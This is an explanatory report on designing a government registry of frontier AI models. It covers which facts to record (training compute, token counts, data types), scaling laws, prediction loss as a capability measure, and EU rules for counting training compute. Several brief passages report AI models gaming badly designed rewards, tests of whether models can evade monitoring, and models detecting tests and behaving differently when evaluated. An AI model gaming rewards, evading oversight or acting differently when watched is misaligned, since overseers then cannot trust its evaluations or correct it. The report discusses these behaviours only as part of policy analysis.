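# Designing an AI model registry: recording training compute, token counts and data categories

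## What an AI model registry is and what it has been proposed to record

An AI model registry is a central database, normally run by a government, in which developers must record specified facts about their most capable AI models. Each entry identifies the company behind a model and gives the model's size, the amount of computation used to train it, and the quantity and kind of training data. Governments have long kept registers of companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found no AI-specific register in the United States, though China had registration schemes for algorithms and chatbots.

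*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024; "the 2024 proposal") defines a registry as a central database of frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models of their time. The database would hold standard commercial information and specific safety-relevant information about the models and the firms that deploy them. Developers would have to file an entry before giving the public access to a frontier model. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has promoted the idea of a registry since 2023 and co-wrote the 2024 proposal, which turned it into a design with named fields.

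Registration differs from licensing. Under a licensing system, an authority decides in advance who may sell a product or practise a trade, and it can withdraw that permission. Under a registry, a developer meets its legal obligation by filing a complete and honest entry, and no official decides whether the model is safe enough to sell. McKernon and colleagues decided against licensing because a licence needs a standard to pass, and they judged tests of AI safety too immature to supply one. Others would go further. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation", under which developers could release a frontier model only once the government could assure the public that it was aligned and safe, and concedes that such a policy raises novel First Amendment questions. *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Third Way, also argues for mandatory vetting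 before release.

In practice, registration is closer to licensing than the definitions suggest. The 2024 proposal would require businesses to use only registered models, and Hadfield points out that suspending a registration could then work as an off-switch, for instance if one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet looked for. The power to suspend a registration because of risk is much like a licensing power, except that it is used after release. A government may have such a power even without a registry. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company had found a way around the model's guardrails. According to Third Way, the government had no systematic finding that Fable posed more risk than other models. A registry would give officials some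 comparable facts about rival models, but they would still have to evaluate the models.

A model card, unlike a registry entry, is a document in which a developer voluntarily describes a model, usually for the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists model cards alongside data sheets, system cards and several other formats, and notes that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of the information a government would want. But the developer chooses what goes in a model card and can leave an awkward figure out of the next one, whereas a registry has the same fields for every developer and there are consequences for leaving one blank.

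Incident databases record harms, whereas a model registry would list models whether or not they had caused any. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI established, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use and left out near-misses and anticipated risks. An investigator with an incident report could use a registry to look up the model involved.

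There are also proposals to register AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by sending emails or signing contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a *Straits Times* article reporting that in November 2026 Singapore was assessing whether it needed a national registry of agents. Such a register would mainly establish who is legally responsible for what an agent does, so training compute and token counts would be of little use in it.

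### From a 2023 essay to a list of fields

The idea of a model registry took shape in July 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the standard for capability. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess at what their peers were testing. They proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 confidentially tell a government office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the model and the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would ask for proof of registration before buying.

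Hadfield and colleagues' argument that registration would separate scrupulous developers from troubling ones is weaker than it looks. They expected nearly everyone who complied to mean no harm, so evaders would stand out. But an evader files nothing, and only someone who already knows that the model exists can notice its missing entry. Identifying evaders therefore depends mostly on the duty on customers, which works well for a model on general sale but hardly at all for one that its developer keeps in-house.

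Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues widened the scheme in April 2024. They proposed that developers report to other developers and independent experts as well as to governments, but share commercially sensitive facts only with governments, including the architecture, compute and data collection of current and upcoming training runs. The 2024 proposal followed in September, with a narrower audience and much more precisely defined fields. In 2026 Hadfield restated the case in terms of "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's word for a state's ability to identify what it governs.

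Each proposal included some measure of scale: "size" in 2023, compute in April 2024, and both parameters and compute in September 2024 and 2026. The proposals differ on what a registry should record about training data, though they agree on nearly everything else. The 2023 version listed a description of the data. The April 2024 version covered collection, curation and filtering, the September version covered only the amount and a choice of types, and in 2026 Hadfield again listed "the nature and sources" of the data.

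### What registration does for other regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a register of medical devices that is useful even though it contains little. Firms that make or distribute devices for the US market register their establishments every year, pay a fee, and generally list the devices they make at each site and the activities they perform on them. According to FDA's *Device Registration and Listing*, the agency therefore knows which sites make which devices, which helps the country prepare for public health emergencies. These requirements apply whether or not a device needs approval. If it does, the firm must get approval before registering, according to NIH's *FDA CDRH Registration and Listing Requirements* (2023). FDA's *Important Reminders about Registration and Listing* warns that an entry "does not denote approval, clearance or authorization" of a facility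 or its devices.

Although the register records little, the agency can act against firms that ignore it without first showing that their devices are dangerous. A device is legally misbranded if its maker fails to register or list it, and that failure is itself a prohibited act, according to training slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2021).

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, is among the more demanding registration schemes. According to *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance in a year must submit a dossier on its physical, toxic and environmental properties. The requirements grow with the tonnage, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also carry out a chemical safety assessment. It has to gather existing data and, as a last resort, commission new studies. ECHA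 then checks the dossier for completeness, partly by hand, and issues a registration number. Without registration, the company may not make or sell the substance in the EU. Ireland's chemicals regulator, the HSA, calls this principle "No Data No Market" in *Registration*. Regulators later use the dossiers to evaluate substances and decide whether to restrict them.

REACH also shows the problems a large register can have. Nineteen years after the law entered into force, the agency's fourth report on its operation still listed data quality and the lack of timely updates among them, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). A completeness check confirms that a company has filled in every field, but checking whether the contents are right is a separate task that takes more work. An AI registry with numerical tolerances would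 have to do this from the first entry.

The 2024 proposal falls between these two. McKernon and colleagues want far more technical detail than the FDA's device list contains, but they ask developers to report what they already know, whereas REACH can require companies to run new tests. Like REACH, their scheme uses quantity as a first filter, but it measures the size of training runs instead of tonnage. The analogy breaks down because outsiders can learn less about AI models on their own. Regulators and academics can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, with published science and often a patent to guide them. Hadfield observes that they cannot do this with the leading AI models, which companies build in secret and at a cost that academic laboratories cannot match. This strengthens the case for a registry, but it also makes errors in the entries harder for outsiders to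 catch.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

Most frontier models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. The GPT-3 family of language models, the forerunners of ChatGPT, ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Some newer designs use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each piece of input. Such a model can have a very large total parameter count but need only as much computation per input as a much smaller model, which is why the 2024 proposal includes both the total and active counts.

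Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often short whole words or fragments of longer ones. Images can also be converted into tokens, each representing a small patch. McKernon and colleagues loosely describe a token as the smallest useful unit of data, "a word or letter" for a language model, and put GPT-3's training data at 499 billion tokens.

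A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one basic arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, regardless of how long training takes. A machine's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A cluster of chips that sustained 10^19 FLOP/s would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to complete 10^26 operations. A cluster ten times as fast would finish in under twelve days, but the training compute would be the same.

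Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, a model learns general patterns from broad data; a language model does this by predicting the next token. Later stages, together called post-training, shape its behaviour and skills. Post-training on human feedback turned a GPT-3 model that could only continue a text into a conversational assistant. Post-training has usually taken much less compute than pretraining but has had a disproportionately large effect on what a model does. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that rules aimed at the scale of pretraining become less effective as progress comes from other sources. The 2024 proposal partly addresses this objection by also counting post-training compute. However, if a developer reports only the total, an official cannot see compute moving from one stage to the other.

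The last basic term is modality, the form that data takes: text, image, audio, video and so on.

### The fields of the 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues recommend the following entries. Only three of the numerical entries have a tolerance, which is the largest permitted gap between the reported figure and the correct one.

| Field | What the developer reports | Tolerance or form |
|---|---|---|
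| Organisation and model identity | Legal name, registration number, address and contacts; names of the model family and version; market status and date of deployment | Exact facts |
| Openness | Licence; whether users have access to the weights (the values of the parameters), the training data and the source code | Answers to set questions |
| Model size | Total parameters; average active parameters across a wide range of inputs | Total within 10 percent of the true value; no tolerance for active parameters |
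| Training compute | Operations in initial training plus any retraining, fine-tuning and other post-training | Within 10 percent of an independent assessment |
| Amount of training data | Number of tokens | Within 5 percent of the correct value |
| Types of training data | Text; images (for example labeled images of people); audio (for example isolated human voices); video; genetic, biological or bioinformatics data; toxicity, volatility and similar properties of chemicals or biological products | Choice from a list |
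| Architecture | General type, major innovations, number and types of layers, external memory, modalities of input and output | High-level description |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the clusters in FLOP/s; own premises or cloud, with the provider's name; less firmly, major changes in capacity and the number and models of chips | Figures and names, without a tolerance |
| Security | Measures to protect weights, training data, source code and personal information | Description |
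| Evaluations | Types, methods and results of tests the developer has already run | Description and results |
| Functions | Main purposes, major alternative uses, links to public documentation | A few plain sentences |
| Monitoring after release | Safety indicators, the levels that trigger a response, response protocols, review policies | Description |

The three tolerances do not all use the same standard. The standard for parameters is the true value, which a developer can get by counting the numbers in a file, so a 10 percent margin is generous. For compute, it is an independent assessment, which requires someone outside the company who can make one. McKernon and colleagues cite "difficulties in measurement" as the reason for allowing a margin on tokens, but they do not explain why it should be half as wide as the other two.

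McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to disclose the sources of their training data or its copyright status, although they promise "amount, type, and provenance" in their report's opening summary. They give several reasons. The quantity of data may make its origins hard to describe accurately. Most companies treat their datasets as a competitive advantage, and a detailed account of sources can expose them to lawsuits and public criticism. Requiring one would therefore provoke strong resistance and might delay or disrupt the whole registry. They leave open the possibility that a later version could track sources and copyright status.

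The proposal leaves out detailed hardware information for security and political reasons. A list of data centers and their locations could guide saboteurs or spies, and details of the equipment inside could help hackers. The proposal does not assume that a government would keep such a list safe, and cites the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. It also finds no clear, immediate benefit to policymakers from having the information. The proposal is not quite consistent, since it includes the types and amounts of hardware among the dangerous details but also recommends, less strongly, requesting the number and models of chips.

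### The purposes a field must serve

McKernon and colleagues propose four purposes for a registry. Officials could monitor frontier AI by tracking what the leading models can do and forecasting where the technology is heading. They could enforce the law because they would know which models a rule covers and whom to contact about them. Legislators could use the registry to distinguish classes of models and write new rules for them. Registry staff would gain technical expertise that is now concentrated in industry.

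These purposes lead to a rule of minimal reporting, under which a registry's designers should "exclude information that cannot be clearly linked to achieving those goals". The reasons given are that every extra field takes up developers' time, gives the registry's staff more to process and adds to what a thief could steal. Entries would be confidential for similar reasons, except that a public search page would let anyone check whether a particular model had been registered.

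As it stands, the rule excludes very little, because almost any fact about a model might help someone draft a future law and so qualify under the third purpose. McKernon and colleagues illustrate that purpose with licensing, tiered access, audits and mandatory off-switches, but insist that the registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Each of those measures would need its own legislation, which is a fair answer to that concern, but a developer could still reasonably be suspicious, since Hadfield and colleagues had already called registration a foundational step towards licensing if the public came to want it.

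The authors left out data sources because including them would have caused resistance and delay, not because the rule excluded them. Data sources are clearly relevant to enforcement, since how a company obtained its data can determine whether it broke the law. In effect, the authors applied two tests, whether a field serves a purpose and whether its benefit outweighs the drawbacks, but wrote down only the first.

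A registry should record each of training compute, token counts and data categories only if the information would let an official make a decision that would be impossible or worse without it, and if that benefit justifies the developer's work, the risk of exposing secrets and the effort of checking that the information is right.

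## Why record compute and data: the argument from training inputs to capability

The case for asking developers about training starts from what goes into a model and ends with what the model might do. In steps:

1. Models trained with more compute, data and parameters are, on average, more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. Developers can report compute, data and parameters cheaply, and before any harm appears.
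4. Therefore a registry should record compute, data and parameters.

McKernon and colleagues draw on this reasoning when they suggest that a registry would help governments use scaling laws to estimate when and where AI will affect society most. The argument works well for sorting models into rough classes but badly for judging an individual model, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, and much of a model's skill now comes from training stages and methods of use that scaling laws don't cover.

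### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. To calculate it, an evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each point in a test text, then averages these values. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

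The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for finite data. A and B set the size of the penalties, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

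Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, showed in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) that the DeepMind paper's constants fitted its data poorly. They recovered the data points from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the size penalty is 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478, or 0.082, and the data penalty is 2,085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658, or 0.075. Adding E gives a loss of 1.974. The table compares Chinchilla with a hypothetical model that has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, as the next section explains, so it is the same for both models.

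| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.958 | 2.031 |

The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.92 for a model trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute, split optimally between model size and data. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise says that each step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. Small errors in a registry's compute figures therefore hardly matter for this purpose. Overstating Chinchilla's compute by 10 percent would change its predicted loss by less than 0.003.

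The formula predicts only loss, and nobody has a formula for predicting capability from loss. OpenAI's models acquired strong skills in mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss fell, but according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it was not at all clear beforehand that those skills would appear at those levels of loss.

### What a token count adds

Developers train small models on very large datasets. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Meta could have reached a lower loss by spending the same compute on a larger model. But a company may run a model billions of times after training it once, and a smaller model costs less on every run.

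An official who saw only the compute figures in the table would think the two models were equally capable. But with the corrected constants, the 7-billion-parameter model reaches a loss that a well-balanced model could have reached with between a fifth and a sixth of the compute. (This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula, since Hoffmann and colleagues' runs went up to only about 500 billion tokens.) If the official saw only the parameter counts, they would dismiss the smaller model, which is far better than its size suggests and cheap enough for many more people to run.

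The token count can be calculated from the training compute and the parameter count, since 5.9 × 10^23 divided by 6 × 7 billion is 14 trillion. For a simple model with a single training stage, the token count therefore adds no information and is useful mainly as a check on the other two entries.

The token count becomes more useful when the training is more complicated. Suppose a developer reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion pretraining tokens. Pretraining would account for about 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so either the other half went into post-training or one of the entries is wrong. The 2024 proposal has no separate field for post-training compute, but the token count allows a rough estimate of it, provided that the count covers pretraining alone. Because the entries have margins of 5 and 10 percent, the estimate is informative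 only when the remainder is large, as it is here.

A token count doesn't measure the quality of the tokens, which has a large effect on capability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the better datasets had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. These models are tiny, and the ratio may not hold at a budget of 10^26 FLOP, which is ten million times larger. But two developers could report the same number of tokens and have data of very different quality, and neither the count nor a list of data types would show the difference.

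### Why the same compute buys more every year

The constants in a scaling law hold only for the training recipe and dataset used to fit them. When researchers improve either, a model needs less compute to reach the same level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 takes about 10^25 in 2026. If it falls tenfold a year, the same capability takes 10^24. A compute figure therefore means little without a date, and even with one, an official can only guess how to convert it to another year's equivalent.

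Developers can also benefit from other companies' compute, in which case their own training compute understates their models' capability. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers some of the stronger model's skill without repeating the work. Companies close behind the leaders can also copy methods that the leaders have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow in this way.

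Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. Around then, developers turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains came partly from what developers chose to train for, which a total number of operations would not show.

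Capability also depends on the compute used to run a model, which a registry of training inputs does not record. A reasoning model with a large budget of output tokens can solve problems that it would fail with a small one, even though its training record is the same in both cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

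Even so, models trained with more compute are more capable on average. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another from the same year will almost certainly be more capable. But an official can infer very little about relative capability from a factor of two or three between models from different companies or years.

### Prediction loss as a rival yardstick

If better methods make compute a poor guide to capability, a registry could instead record a training result that already reflects those methods. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

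OpenAI published its own record, measured on a private sample of its code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, without claiming to know which. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. (These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's because the test text is different, and comparing the two would be meaningless.)

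In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that met at a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

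The cause of the break is less clear. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute makes loss fall ever more slowly, so a sudden steepening needs a burst of compute, better methods, or both. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests similarly that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare computing capacity all at once. The break could also be a measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a worry that OpenAI's chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact, but doubts it.

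Input fields would have helped here. With the compute and token count of each of the 13 models, an official could use a scaling law to calculate how much of the fall in loss to expect from scale alone, and attribute the rest to better methods or data. Neither loss nor compute alone is enough to separate these effects.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he considers it a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model and leave its pretraining loss where it was. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

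| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game a loss target. He adds that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or behave in ways its developer did not intend. He would rather combine several measures, including capability benchmarks run after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

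Loss can also change without a matching change in measured capability. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers for this gap, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

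### Whether a registry should store a loss figure

Most of Kaplan's objections are about limits, and they are much weaker when the figure is only one entry among many. A developer has a strong reason to game a number that can halt its work, but less reason to game one that goes into a confidential file. Making the figures comparable is a harder problem, because loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits text. If one tokenizer averages four bytes of text per token and another averages three, two models that predict the same text equally well might report losses of 0.82 and 0.61, respectively.

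Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that laboratories report bits per byte instead so that their models can be compared, according to thezvi. A developer calculates this by dividing the total loss over the test text by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the number of bytes in the text, so the unit does not depend on the tokenizer. Microsoft has already shown that companies can compare models. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and Suleyman called the access to the test set a special case.

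A registry could apply that arrangement generally by supplying the test text itself and keeping it secret, since a model that has trained on the text will score too well. Officials would also have to specify when in training the developer takes the measurement because, as Pachocki concedes, newer methods blur the line between pretraining and later training. The field would apply only to models that predict text.

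On those terms, a loss figure is worth recording. Measuring it takes one short test run, and an official who has both the loss and the compute figures can tell whether a company is advancing by using more compute or by working more efficiently. Neither figure is enough alone. A loss figure that each developer measures on its own text is much less useful, though an official could still use it to follow one company's models over time. Confidential reporting would also remove the main drawback OpenAI mentions, which is that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

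### From capability to harm

More capable models can do more harm, in the sense that a model that knows nothing about computer networks cannot help someone break into one. But the harm depends on particular skills, and a general score is an average over many. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay that criticises Altman's remark about logarithms, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities at all. Even if it does, two models with the same overall score may differ widely in biology or hacking, and a compute figure would not show a regulator the difference. The list of data types in the 2024 proposal partly addresses this, since it includes biological and chemical data.

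A model's capability to do harm also differs from its inclination to do so. A model might do harm because a user asks it to or because it pursues something its developer did not intend, and the second need not become more likely as models grow. IT之家 reports that on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the larger models did better. Kaplan cautions that the models' greater awareness of being tested complicates the result. A large training run is therefore a reason to examine a model closely, but a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

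### Cheap and early

Developers plan a training run around its compute and data, so they know both figures roughly before they start and more accurately when they finish. The figures are therefore easy to report, at least where the registry's definitions match the company's own records. Estimates are also available before anyone can test the finished model.

The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues loses most of that head start because it requires registration before public deployment, when the developer already has a finished model and has usually tested it. An official who wants to know whether the model can write malicious code would learn more from the test results, which the proposal also lists as a field, than from the operation and token counts. Training inputs would give useful warning only if developers reported them before or during training.

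Even when they are reported late, input figures have two advantages over test results. They stay comparable for longer, because a FLOP in 2026 is the same as a FLOP in 2020, while the benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Input figures also don't depend on how the finished model behaves, whereas models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently as a result.

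### Uses that do not depend on a close link

A defender of the 2024 proposal can accept nearly all of these objections and still want the fields, because predicting capability is only one of their uses. McKernon and colleagues also want officials to be able to tell which models a law covers, and a record of compute, parameters and tokens helps to identify a model. If a company releases a "new" version with identical figures, it has probably changed only the name or the packaging. If the compute has doubled, officials know the model has had substantial further training, whatever it is called.

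A law may also use compute to decide which developers owe extra duties, such as safety testing. Such a rule works if it selects a sensible group without too much burden, so compute needs only a loose relationship with capability. Including a developer unnecessarily creates some extra paperwork, but missing a dangerous model is worse. One sign of that risk is Kaplan's statement, reported by IT之家, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. A later section covers where to set the threshold. Officials can apply the rule knowing only whether each developer is over the threshold, but the actual compute figures let them work out how many models a different threshold would cover before they change it.

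Finally, officials can use a registry to track trends in training inputs without relying on the uncertain link between inputs and capability. They would still need that link to forecast what models will be able to do. Growth in training compute bears on decisions about electricity supply and chip exports, and a shift towards small models trained on more data would suggest that capable models were becoming cheaper to run. Without a registry, a government learns a fact like the one Kaplan gave about the 2026 Claude models only when a company decides to publish it.

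## Training compute: what counts and how it is measured

An official could compare Kaplan's figure for the 2026 Claude models, mostly under 10^26 FLOP, with another company's only if both companies counted the same operations. Much of the work behind a modern model happens outside the main training run. Developers use existing models to write training data, train extra models to grade the main model's answers, and abandon runs that go badly. The compute field in the 2024 proposal lists the stages of training to include but does not specify whether most of these activities count.

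The European Union has a fuller rule because its AI Act imposes duties based on training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the company behind it must notify the European Commission. An annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate the figure. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and listed no other version in late August 2026, although a law-firm note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives them dates in April and July 2026.

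### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission defines training compute narrowly and broadly. The narrow definition covers all compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. This figure helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The broad definition, cumulative training compute, is used for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It is based on recital 111 in the Act's preamble, which covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

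One model can therefore have two correct figures. The European Commission has not always distinguished between them, and its FAQ describes the 10^23 threshold in terms of cumulative compute. A registry that copied the European rule would have to label its field to show which figure it contains.

Providers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A chip can handle numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of the bit count roughly doubles the operations it can do per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, supports equal counting because a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

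### Counting from the hardware

A developer can estimate compute from the machines it used:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak theoretical speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Assuming 50 percent utilisation, the compute is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

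The number of chips and the hours are recorded, but utilisation is harder to determine. Common monitoring tools report the share of time a chip was active, which can be close to 100 percent even when the chip completes fewer than half the operations it could. The formula needs the share of possible operations that the chip completes. Erben and colleagues put this between 20 and 60 percent for language models. It is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. H and U must also refer to the same number format. An H100's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, so mixing the two makes the result wrong by a factor of about two.

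### Counting from the architecture

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training, with repeats counted each time. (The next section defines a token count more fully.)

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a neural network, which is mostly multiplying lists of numbers by grids of parameters. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so running a token through the model, called a forward pass, takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction. At each layer, this backward pass does two calculations, each the same size as the forward one. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other finds how much the layer's inputs contributed, so that the process can be repeated in the layer before.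 Together they take 4 operations per parameter, which makes 6 in all. Updating the parameters adds very little because it happens once per batch, which often contains millions of tokens.

The factor depends on the training procedure. During fine-tuning, a developer may freeze some parameters. Each frozen parameter needs only 4 operations per token because the developer does not have to calculate how to change it. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass and raises the factor from 6 to 8. The Commission lets providers leave this recalculation out of their count. A developer using the hardware method has to use a utilisation figure that also excludes the recalculation, or it may overstate its compute by a third.

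**Long contexts.** The formula ignores attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to those before it. The cost of attention grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, its context. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × width², where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Attention adds about 2 × layers × context × width operations per token to the forward pass, compared with 2P, or 24 × layers × width², for everything else. Dividing one by the other gives the share that the formula misses:

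extra compute ≈ context / (12 × width)

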